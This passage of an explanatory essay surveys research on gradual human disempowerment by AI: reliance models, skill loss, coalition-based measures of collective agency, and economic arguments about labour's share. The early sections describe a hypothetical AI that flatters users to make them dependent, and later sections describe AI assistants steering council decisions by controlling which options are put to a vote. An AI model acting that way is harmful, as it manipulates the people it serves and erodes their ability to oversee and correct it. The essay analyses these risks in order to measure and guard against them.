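Here η is how strongly the AI's latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A flattering message has a high η. The last factor slows growth as ε approaches 1, when the person follows everything.

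Oberman's index of disempowerment compares what a person could have attained at the start without any AI with what she can now expect to attain, judged by her original goals. It counts the harm that past advice has already done to her circumstances and the control she has lost, measured by how much worse she could do if the AI gave the worst possible advice from now on. It then subtracts a credit for the help the AI actually gives. With a perfectly kind adviser, the index can stay at zero while ε rises, because the credit cancels the lost control, even though she does well only as long as the adviser remains kind.

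A small example shows when an AI would gain from making someone dependent on it. Each round, a person chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she always picks the hard task, but the AI advises the easy one. The AI aims for approval. A plain answer earns it 1 point, while a flattering message earns 0.9 and raises her reliance from 0 to 0.01. Reliant users are more approving, so this increase earns the AI an extra 0.01 points in every later round. The AI values each round at 95% of the one before.

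Flattery in the first round therefore loses 0.1 points immediately and gains a little less than 0.01 in each later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains total 0.097 points, which is less than the initial loss. In a session of 16 rounds, they total 0.102, which is slightly more. If the session never ended and reliance never faded, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI would flatter for 64 rounds and then stop. By then the person would follow its advice about 47% of the time, and could count on doing the task she values in only slightly more than half of all rounds.

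Oberman invented these numbers to show how the mechanism works. It depends on several assumptions:

- The AI can recommend anything the person could have done herself. This is reasonable for a chatbot.
- When she doesn't follow the advice, she ignores it completely. Real people also learn from advice they reject. A driver told to take an odd turn may guess that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third route.
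- Her goals never change, so the model leaves out the second of Sharma's conditions.
- Her skills never fade. Oberman notes that fading skills would add a further loss.
- Approval rises with reliance. Without this, the AI would have no reason to build reliance at all.

The last assumption fits the warm ratings that Sharma and colleagues found, but those ratings don't confirm it, since users may have liked the flagged conversations because the AI agreed with them. The two papers also describe different dangers. Sharma and colleagues worry about training on short-term approval, because the answer that harms the user is often the one she likes best today. In Oberman's example, the harmful message is slightly less popular today, so an AI that optimized only for the current round would never send it. Both problems could exist at once, and a company that trained its chatbot to keep subscribers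 for years would have reason to watch for the one in Oberman's example.

In the model, testing the AI once before release achieves little, because users' reliance is low then and conversation later raises it. Wiping the AI's influence on users after every short session removes its incentive to flatter them. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control a person can lose. Neither of these two measures repairs harm already done, and both have a drawback, because people value an assistant that remembers them.

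### From a person's lost skill to humanity's

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, use the word "enfeeblement" for a loss of this kind across a whole civilisation. If machines do everything that takes knowledge, people have little reason to spend years acquiring it or passing it on, and after a generation or two they could not take the work back even if they wanted to.

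No study comes close to testing this. The trials tested what people could do, but on groups far too small to represent a whole society. Sharma and colleagues had far more data, but a transcript doesn't show which skills a user has gained or lost. Even if many individuals lose skills, the argument holds only if those are skills people need to judge or correct AI, experts lose them too, and people can't recover them in time.

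Many lost skills fail the first requirement. A useful test is whether people can notice a mistake without the skill. A driver whose navigation app is wrong arrives at the wrong house, and can see that without knowing how to read a map. But a polyp that the AI misses may go unnoticed for years, until it has become cancer, so somebody has to be able to see it on the screen. Code with a security hole can run perfectly until a criminal finds it. This is a reason to preserve skill in reading scans and debugging, but not in mental arithmetic at the till.

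Some skills matter as a backup, even where a mistake would be obvious. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars and later resumed the lessons, partly in case an enemy disabled GPS. Losing that skill, the standard example of a harmless loss, was harmless only while GPS worked. Other skills matter because people build on them. Liu and colleagues give this reason for choosing fractions, since a pupil who never masters them will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator.

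The second requirement is also demanding. A society needs enough people who can read scans or debug code, and everyone else needs to know whom to trust, as is already the case with bridges and vaccines. The danger is that too few new experts may be trained. Today's senior engineers learned to find faults by making them as juniors, and the trial by Shen and Tamkin suggests that juniors who leave the work to an AI learn less. The shortage could go unnoticed until a profession's older members retired.

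It is unclear whether people could relearn a skill in time, and none of these studies measured how long relearning takes. A doctor who has grown careless might need a few weeks, but a country with no one left to teach the subject would need far longer. AI tutors could speed this up, unless people need the lost skill to check what the tutor teaches.

Experts can't replace a person's ability to know what they value. The woman in the forest example can ask an engineer whether a bridge will hold, but she has to judge for herself how much the forest matters to her. If many people left that judgement to AI, the effect on society would depend on whether the errors pointed in the same direction. If a thousand residents had an AI write their comments on the development and the drafts misstated their views at random, the errors would roughly cancel out. If every draft leaned slightly towards building,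 the council would see more support for building than the residents actually felt.

Sharma and colleagues describe how competition could spread such errors. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people. If the teams win because they are faster, and the people in them no longer put their own values into the work, more and more important work will drift away from what anyone wants. The argument holds only if the drift is systematic and customers don't notice or don't care. Both conditions seem more likely for a public comment or a policy paper than for a hammer, which a buyer can try out.

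Society also can't simply set limits from outside, because, as Oberman observes, the people who would have to cap AI's influence use AI themselves. His guarantees hold for one person and one adviser, so they don't establish that a legislature would stay independent if all its members consulted the same assistant.

### The case that AI enlarges personal agency

Agency includes the power to change what happens, and AI can increase that power. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI assistance. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can use AI to check whether an eviction notice is valid and to answer it in good legal English. Someone who struggles to read can have a contract explained at any hour, as many times as they like. Most of these people had no relevant skill to lose by relying on AI.

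People can also put the effort AI saves them into other things. A shopkeeper who leaves her accounts to an AI may be worse at bookkeeping after five years but have opened a second shop. Her weaker bookkeeping would not make her disempowered, because it was only a means to running her business. Sharma and colleagues share much of this view. They expect AI to empower people greatly in many cases and call for research on those cases too.

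The study's figures can't show whether people gain or lose on balance, because it was designed to find harm. Nobody has counted the users in the same 1.5 million conversations who came away with a clearer idea of what they wanted, or with the courage to do it. Even if they outnumbered the harmed users a hundred to one, the published rates would be the same.

But people keep the abilities a tool gives them only while they have the tool. If the provider doubles the price, changes what the model recommends or withdraws it, the shopkeeper has to accept this or relearn her accounts while running two shops. She faces a similar risk with electricity, which is why many countries regulate its price and supply. Unlike electricity, however, the model also advises her on whether to open the second shop.

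Some gains also disappear when everyone has them, as with the job applicants who each send a thousand applications, but gains that don't come at anyone's expense remain. However many other people use the same system, a patient still benefits when a doctor finds a polyp early, and people still benefit from understanding the contracts they sign.

The strongest part of the case is that people can use the same AI in different ways. In Liu's second experiment, participants who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who had worked alone. But of those who said they had used the AI, about 70% mainly asked it for answers. They were doing fractions for a few dollars, and people with more at stake might choose differently.

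## Who decides: measuring collective human agency

Adding up what each person can do alone is a poor guide to what people can do as a group. Everyone in a town might choose their own job, doctor and newspaper, while an AI system that no council can overrule sets the price of water. The residents would have plenty of personal agency, but they could not change the price even if they all agreed. Conversely, one vote almost never decides a national election, but voters together can remove a government.

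*Collective Agency Freedom as the Engine of a Common Good Dynamic* criticises existing measures of agency for focusing on individual choice. It proposes instead measuring people's freedom to imagine things together, to organise around shared goals and to achieve those goals.

Sensible personal choices can also erode the knowledge that people share. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a mathematical model in which good decisions require both a community's general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who work out a problem for themselves learn about their own case and add a little to the general knowledge. AI agents that give tailored advice save them the effort, so general knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks. According to MIT's account of the model, moderately accurate AI can benefit people on balance, but very accurate AI makes them worse off. The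 model is theoretical, but it describes a loss that, as with the job applicants, nobody could repair by changing only their own habits.

### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) tried to make such losses measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Their model is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

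A decisive coalition is a set of members whose agreement is enough to settle the group's choice. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any group of three or more is decisive, but only groups of exactly three are minimal. The mathematical objects behind this idea, called simple games or voting games, can represent contracts and manuals as well as voting methods, according to *Computability of simple games* (2007).

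Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures:

- **Distribution:** which groups are decisive, and whether the power to decide is spread over many groups or concentrated in a few.
- **Size:** how many members a minimal coalition has.
- **Composition:** who belongs to the minimal coalitions, and in particular how many members are human.

A hypothetical example shows how the measures work. A town's planning committee has five human members and decides by majority. Any three members can carry a vote, and there are ten ways to choose three, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, all human. The town then replaces the members with AI systems one at a time.

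| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing the first human with an AI changes a fifth of the seats but removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI members, one coalition is still all human, six have two humans and one AI, and three have one human and two AIs. The third replacement removes the last all-human coalition and lets the AI members decide alone. Minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so their size alone does not reveal these changes.

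With two AI members, the three people together can still block any plan, because the AI members need at least one human vote to pass it. But people can pass a plan without AI support only if all three agree. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that high-stakes fields require at least one person in every decisive coalition. Such a rule would therefore protect people's power to block plans better than their power to pass them.

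### Fewer people, or more AI members

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose collective agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose the town removes two committee members and leaves their seats empty because software now handles the routine cases. Any two of the remaining three people can settle a question. The minimal coalitions are still entirely human, but each has two members instead of three, and the number of such coalitions has fallen from ten to three.

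In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides, as in the table. How much power they gain depends partly on whether they vote alike. Suppose the two AI members run on the same model and always agree, while the three people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair loses only when all three people oppose it, so it wins seven times out of eight. Each person is on the winning side five times out of eight, compared with eleven times out of sixteen on the old all-human committee. The table would be the same if the two AI members disagreed half the time, so a count of coalitions is incomplete without data on how often their members vote together.

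It is also unclear whose vote an AI member casts. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a possible future in which ballots have hundreds of items and AI helps people vote or even votes for them. Such a proxy is an AI delegate, meaning a system that acts for a particular person or group. If a woman's delegate votes as she would have, and she can check and overrule it, it makes sense to count the vote as hers. But she would use a delegate because she doesn't have time to study hundreds of items, so she would check few of its votes. Researchers studying coalitions could count the same ballot as entirely human or entirely AI, depending on how they classified delegates.

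### Agenda control

Moon and Boudreaux call their third route agenda control. People keep all the votes, but AI influences which options reach them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes because people would not know about the options an AI had left out.

Even the order of the options can be enough. Suppose three councillors must choose between a library, a park and a clinic for an empty site. Ann prefers the library to the park and the park to the clinic. Ben prefers the park to the clinic and the clinic to the library. Cara prefers the clinic to the library and the library to the park. Two of the three prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the library. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, so whoever orders the votes picks the winner:

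| First vote | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Library beats park | Clinic beats library | Clinic |
| Park beats clinic | Library beats park | Library |
| Clinic beats library | Park beats clinic | Park |

Voters who know the order of the votes can change the result by voting strategically. In the first row, Ann sees that her vote for the library will lead to the clinic, her last choice. If she votes for the park instead, it wins both rounds. But an organiser who expected this and wanted the clinic could hold the vote between park and clinic first. Ben would then see that the park would lose to the library, his last choice, and would vote for the clinic, which would win both rounds. The organiser can still pick the winner, but needs to know how well the councillors plan ahead.

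Many real choices have no such circle. If councillors are deciding how much to spend on a library and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the middle councillor's ideal beats every other amount, whatever the order of the votes. The organiser can still gain control by offering only one alternative to the present budget. Suppose the library gets £20,000 a year and the three councillors would like £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000. An AI assistant lets them choose only between £79,000 and the present budget. The councillor who wants £50,000 accepts £79,000, because it misses her ideal by £29,000 and the present budget misses it by £30,000. The one who wants £60,000 also accepts. The proposal passes on human votes alone, and the council spends £19,000 more than even the highest amount any member wanted.

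*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) studies an AI mediator that proposes compromises, which simulated voters accept or reject. Like the councillors above, the simplest of these voters accept any proposal that is closer to their ideal than the alternative. Such a mediator could help people find an agreement they would have missed. It could also steer them, depending on how it chooses among the many proposals that would pass.

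The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, reports that US agencies use AI tools to sort public comments on proposed rules. This sorting would amount to agenda control if an unusual objection ended up in a category that officials never read. The report doesn't establish that this has happened.

People can control agendas too. Some AI companies have invited the public to help decide how their models should behave. The Ash Center (2024), a Harvard centre that studies democracy, argues that this falls short of democratic control because the company chooses which questions to ask.

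Agenda control is hard to measure by counting votes. The three councillors have three minimal coalitions of two people each, whoever sets the order of the votes. The measures could detect the problem if researchers asked which groups can bring about each outcome, including outcomes that never came to a vote. They would then find that no group of councillors could get a £50,000 budget. But someone would have to record the options the AI discarded.

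### The model's end state

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They offer it as a reference point for measuring how far a society has moved towards an irreversible loss.

A human dictator fits this description. In the formal version given by *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which deals with combining the beliefs of several parties, the sole member of a decisive coalition is a dictator. A podcast episode by Qureshi describes a scenario that leads to dictatorship, in which companies replace their staff with AI systems intensely loyal to a few people at the top. If one person ended up with all the power, the only minimal coalition would be entirely human, even though almost everyone else would have lost their say.

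The formal end state also includes unanimity. If nothing can happen without everyone's agreement, the whole of humanity is the only decisive coalition, and so the only minimal one. Nobody could impose anything on anyone else, but any one person could stop everyone from acting. The end state therefore covers both the most concentrated way of deciding and the most widely shared one.

RAND's published summary of the model mentions neither case. In the RAND interview, however, Boudreaux describes an end state in which AIs are in control and would have to decide to hand power back. His description adds to the formal condition the question of who belongs to the coalition. Size can distinguish the other two cases, since the dictator's coalition has one member and the unanimous one has billions. But a larger coalition isn't always better or worse, because a very small one concentrates power and a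 very large one may be unable to agree on anything.

The end state is alarming only if "every choice" covers the rules of society, including the rules for changing who decides. A bakery owner may make every choice about her business, but her staff can leave, her customers can buy bread elsewhere and a court can overrule her.

In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) studies groups that can vote to replace their own voting method, and calls a method self-maintaining if no such vote can replace it. Dictators who care only about getting what they want have no reason to vote for a different method. Under unanimity, one person who benefits from the rule can block its replacement. Dictatorship and unanimity could therefore both be hard to escape, even though people would still hold all the formal power.

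### Influence that does not show up in the votes

The coalition model works best where everyone can see who has a vote, but much influence comes from advice. Suppose each member of the all-human planning committee consults the same AI assistant, follows its recommendation in half of their votes, and is otherwise equally likely to vote either way. If the members do this independently, each votes with the assistant 75% of the time, and the committee as a whole does so 90% of the time. The assistant therefore has slightly more success without a vote than the two identical AI members had with two votes out of five, even though all ten minimal coalitions are still human.

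The example is exaggerated in one way, because real people who ignore advice don't vote at random and may share a strong view of their own. But it shows why a group can rely heavily on an assistant even when each member relies on it only a little. The risk would be smaller if members consulted different assistants that made different mistakes.

Such an adviser might be popular. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey about community decisions, 47.8% of respondents chose AI assistance with spending local taxes or resources, and 28.0% chose human assistance. For local services, the figures were 46.7% and 35.8%. The project distinguishes AI assistance from letting AI replace human decision-making altogether, but the committee example suggests that the two can be close in practice if everyone takes the same advice.

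A person can have the right to reject advice but be afraid to use it. An official may have to explain herself if she overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong, but she can blame the system if she follows it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says real approval requires that the person be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise, approval can become a formality that leaves her responsible for results she could not control. Having the AI explain itself or state its confidence doesn't solve the problem, because this has not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

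Human disenfranchisement is harder to recognise when people still formally approve the decisions that AI systems make. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in a Christian conservative outlet, counts a loan decided by a bank's algorithm as disenfranchisement even if a person signs the form. An organisation chart would still show the signer as the decision-maker.

Markets are a different problem, because no one votes on the outcome. Hammer Co.'s customers could together have saved the workers' jobs by paying a little more for hammers, so in theory they were a decisive coalition. But they didn't know one another, and each could save money by letting the others pay. The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes competition as probably the most central process in disempowerment, partly because it can trap everyone in a bad situation that no one can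 escape by acting alone. A coalition model can include markets, but only if it limits itself to groups that could realistically organise. Counting every group whose combined purchases would be enough would greatly overstate people's collective agency.

### One number for human agency

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, start from what people can change, whatever the formal rules. They describe "effective human agency" as a number from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. To score highly, people need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to set important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but they don't have to supervise every action.

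This definition covers the committee that always follows its assistant and the official who is afraid to object. Counting votes would miss both. But Sienicki and Sienicki offer the number only as shorthand. They do not specify how to calculate it, how influence is distributed among people, or which decisions people must still be able to contest. A world ruled by one person could therefore score high or low, depending on whose influence the assessor counts. Moon and Boudreaux's measures are better at showing who holds power, provided the formal rules match what happens in practice.

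Sienicki and Sienicki suggest narrower quantities that researchers could estimate, such as the chance of noticing a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the chance of stopping it once noticed. For example, if a city notices eight in ten faults in its automated benefits system in time and corrects half of those, it corrects four in ten overall. A city that, like the head of Hammer Co., could not in practice switch its software off would score badly on the second measure.

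*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a metric of total human power for an AI system to increase, which accounts for how fairly people share that power. The paper leaves out how far people can influence one another's power, so the metric does not yet cover much of politics.

### Audits, benchmarks and the data so far

In June 2026, Boudreaux said RAND was still developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. He suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI's authority covers.

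A low override rate is ambiguous. If doctors reject 2% of an AI's recommendations, the AI may be right 98% of the time or the doctors may have stopped looking. Researchers could test this by inserting some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the doctors reject. Trends would also be more informative than single figures, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend monitoring the composition of coalitions over time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise suggests long-term studies to detect a loss of control in armed forces, but argues that even this narrower field needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

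Another kind of assessment covers how organisations make decisions about AI. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) defines milestones towards democratic control that can help evaluate a company's attempts to involve the public. A high level would show that people had a say in how a company built its AI, but not how much say they kept in the offices and councils that used it.

The available data mostly concern single users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated requests. The tests covered six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Another language model marked each answer out of ten. In one test, a statistics student asked for help working out a problem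 without being told the answer. One assistant responded with guiding questions and scored ten, while another explained the answer and scored zero.

The assistants' support for users' agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at respecting users' values. The tests of this used deliberately odd values, such as caring about palindromes more than money, to see whether the assistant would push the user towards the conventional choice. More capable models did not consistently do better. The models are now at least a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

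Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency. Some of its standards are disputable, since an experienced user may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question. The tests also use simulated people, so they measure what assistants do rather than what happens to their users. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, but they too measured individual empowerment because it was easier to investigate.

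An assistant could score ten on every test in the benchmark and still write the only budget proposal that a council sees. To find out whether the councillors had lost control, an auditor would need the proposals the assistant rejected, the advice each councillor received, and evidence that the council could pass a budget of its own.

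## Why economies and states have needed people

A council that had lost control of its budget might still look after the town if whoever controlled the money needed the residents. A town soon stops working without bakers, nurses and tax clerks, so whoever controls the money has a reason to keep them fed, healthy and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of dependence has protected people throughout history, and that AI could end that protection without anyone intending it.

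### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues published the argument in January 2025 and presented it that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In shortened form, it runs:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep these systems in line with human wishes: deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
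3. If the systems rely less on human work and thought, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so a fault in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift far enough, people will lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

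Most of the argument depends on the idea that economies and states serve people because they rely on them. If votes alone kept governments and markets in line, people would still be in charge even if AI took over every job. The claim about bad rewards does not depend on job losses. For example, a lender that earns most from customers who misread their contracts could use AI now to find more of them. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the reasoning about reliance to culture, which has so far needed human minds to copy it, but economies and states leave better records for testing that reasoning.

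### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control is deliberate steering of a system, for example by voting, boycotts or law. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve human interests because it cannot run without human work and thought.

Suppose a company runs a bus from a suburb at five every morning because hospital cleaners pay to ride it, and the hospital can't open without them. Their neighbours also use the bus to catch an early train. No voter asked for the bus, and no law requires it. If robots cleaned the hospital, the bus might lose most of its fares and stop running, even though nobody had decided that the suburb should do without it.

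Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society without it. Much of explicit control also depends on it. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend. Even an election needs officials to count the votes and police who will obey the winner.

Implicit alignment is also hard to test, because every society has had it. Pensioners are the closest thing to a test case, since they do little paid work but receive a large part of public spending in rich countries. They vote in large numbers and many own their homes, which suggests that votes and property can protect people whom no employer needs. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who include their children and mostly expect to retire one day, and a whole population without useful work would not have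 those allies.

### Work, wages and demand

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate how an economy serves people. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money. Customers have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI did that work instead, the money would go to the AI's owners, households would have less to spend, and firms would make more of what other buyers wanted.

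According to the paper, labour in the United States has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70%. The spending figure is still about right. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts it at 67.9% in 2024, up from about 60% in the 1960s.

Labour's share has been less steady. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' figure is seven points higher, but it covers the whole economy and the bureau's covers only business output outside farming, so the gap doesn't show a decline. The bureau's own measure has fallen, though, from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026). Later revisions may have changed these figures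 slightly, but hardly by enough to explain an eleven-point fall.

Most of that fall came before AI could do much office work, and Gulf Daily News attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. Wages and demand are also less closely linked than the coffee example suggests. Labour's share fell by about a sixth after 2000, yet consumer spending rose slightly as a share of GDP. Profits, pensions, public health insurance and borrowing can all pay for what households consume. The spending figure doesn't show which households did the buying, however, and an economy could cater more and more to the rich without changing it.

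### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people receive 80 of them as income. The other 20 go into replacing and adding machines. AI then raises output to 2,000 and human income to 160. People's income has doubled, but their share of output has fallen from 80% to 8%.

This is relative disempowerment. Everyone can afford more than before, but firms that once made four-fifths of their sales to people now make less than a tenth of them to people. An engineer who could work on hearing aids or on cooling pumps for data centres will find that most of the spending is on pumps. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that almost all economic activity might end up serving AI operations that mean nothing to people.

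The illustration assumes that firms reinvest all their earnings instead of paying them out, or that those firms' owners no longer control them. If human shareholders received the other 1,840 units, human income would be far more than 160. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have described a "production web" of automated companies that mostly trade with one another. Human shareholders could still legally demand their money, so such an economy would require them to lose that power or fail to use it.

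Absolute disempowerment could follow if people and AI companies compete for resources in fixed supply. Suppose both spend a quarter of their income on land and energy. At first, people earn 80 of the economy's 100 units of income and buy 80% of the land and energy. After the boom, total spending on these resources has risen from 25 units to 500, so prices are twenty times higher. People's income has only doubled, and they can afford 8% of the supply. They might have unlimited films and games but struggle to pay for food and heating.

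If people owned the land, they would collect the 500 in rent, so the scenario holds only if they have already sold or lost most of it. A government could also reserve farmland for food, as many do now, and AI might raise the harvest from each hectare or find new sources of energy. People therefore go from relative to absolute disempowerment only if a resource stays scarce, they don't own it, and the state doesn't protect their access to it.

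### Whether people would still have useful work

People have found new jobs after every earlier wave of automation. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will continue, because looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left the thinking to people, while AI could do the new jobs as well. Employers also pay payroll tax and sick leave for a person but not for a program. And if young people expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

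In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the stage at which artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every task that people can. They divide jobs into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. On this view, new jobs only recombine old tasks. For example, someone who writes prompts for an AI drafts a request, reads the answer and decides whether to try again.

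Whether wages keep rising depends on how hard human tasks can get. If there is no upper limit and enough hard tasks remain, wages may rise forever. If the brain's capacity sets a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if AI takes over so many tasks at once that too many workers compete for the rest. Wages can then recover once firms have built more machines for people to work alongside.

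Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why the few tasks left to people could matter so much. In their model, production requires many tasks, and the scarcest one limits total output. Suppose robots can make hammers at almost no cost, but a person must inspect every box. Hammers become very cheap, and most of their price goes to the inspectors. In a preliminary calculation, they find that if machines became infinitely productive at all the work someone could do remotely at a computer, about a third of the US economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. With a more generous assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, output would more than triple.

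They then consider three possible futures:

- If machines can do every task, owners of capital eventually receive all income.
- If a few per cent of tasks always need people, labour eventually receives all of it, because everything else becomes almost free.
- If the human part keeps shrinking but never quite disappears, capital's share can stay near its present level of just over a third.

In the projection based on past American business, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so people could not tell from growth figures which one they were heading for. The estimates of past automation also call for caution, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over each year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

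In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines will eventually be able to do everything and that computing power will keep growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must grow if the economy is to grow, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. In his model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, though people may still do some of it, and people may go on doing supplementary work.

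Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because her time is worth more in court. In the same way, AI might be better at everything but still leave some work to people. Restrepo agrees that people would still earn wages but denies that this would preserve their place in the economy. If AI did half of the essential work and people did the other half, the economy would soon run short of the work people did, because only AI's half could grow without limit. AI would then have to do both kinds of work, and a worker would earn only the value of the computing it would take to do her job.

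Labour's share of income can therefore be no larger than

H ÷ (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work. If H is 80 and Q is 20, the limit is 80%. If Q grows to 1,920, it is 4%. In the earlier illustration people kept 8% of a 2,000-unit economy, so at least half of their income would have to come from property or the state. That end point may be a long way off. By the estimates Restrepo uses, human brains together still perform at least tens of thousands of times as many calculations per second as all the world's computers.

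Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, while Korinek and Suh predict that wages would collapse. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Restrepo's proof compares the new economy with one that has people but no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic equations, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines do no tasks. Workers would still earn what they could without machines, but they would lose what machines had added to their wages, which is most of what people in rich countries earn now.

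Even that minimum is not guaranteed. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always withdraw to an AI-free zone and live as before. But if they lived by farming, they would need land and would have to bid against the AI economy for it. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply. Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources such as minerals can hold back growth and make wages fall further.

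People might remain essential for several kinds of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that walking over rough ground is easy for people but hard for machines. If one essential physical task always needed people, labour would keep a constant share of income under a common formula for how cognitive and physical work combine. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that the bottleneck is checking what AI produces, since unchecked work could look valuable but be worthless. Checking would keep people in work only if they were better at it than other AI systems and someone paid them to do it.

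Society could also decide to keep some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human doctor if a machine could treat a sick child better. Judges may be different, because people who want a human judge may care less about the quality of the verdict than about having a fellow citizen answer for it.

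The models generally imply that labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines take over all essential work. Whether they will depends on the last few per cent of tasks, and nobody has evidence about those.

### Whether owning the machines would protect people

People could lose their wages and still be rich, because the machines would earn income for their owners that could be shared. Restrepo suggests sharing it through a universal payment, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. There would be enough money to do this, since in an economy of 2,000, a 5% tax would raise 100, more than people's entire income before the boom.

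The difficulty with redistribution is ensuring that the payments continue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to care whether they can work, but if they depend on its payments, it has power over them instead. Giving people shares in computing power would make them less dependent on each year's budget, but they would still need courts to enforce their ownership.

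Private ownership has similar limits. The richest tenth of American households own most of the shares, so capital income could keep people in control of the economy without helping most of them. Owners may also lose control themselves, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in his essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). He mainly compares them to landed aristocrats, who kept their estates in the Industrial Revolution but lost power to the people who built and ran the new industries.

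Fast growth makes it harder for passive owners to keep their share of the economy. If someone's wealth grows by 3% a year and the economy grows by 10%, her share falls by almost three-quarters in twenty years. An owner who held a broad fund and reinvested everything could avoid this if most new wealth came from companies whose stock she could buy. She would still have to trust managers whose work she might not understand, and at a firm like Hammer Co. those managers would be AI systems.

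The analogy with aristocrats fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations because the law kept protecting their property. Whether owners would keep that protection in an AI economy depends on what the state needs from them.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

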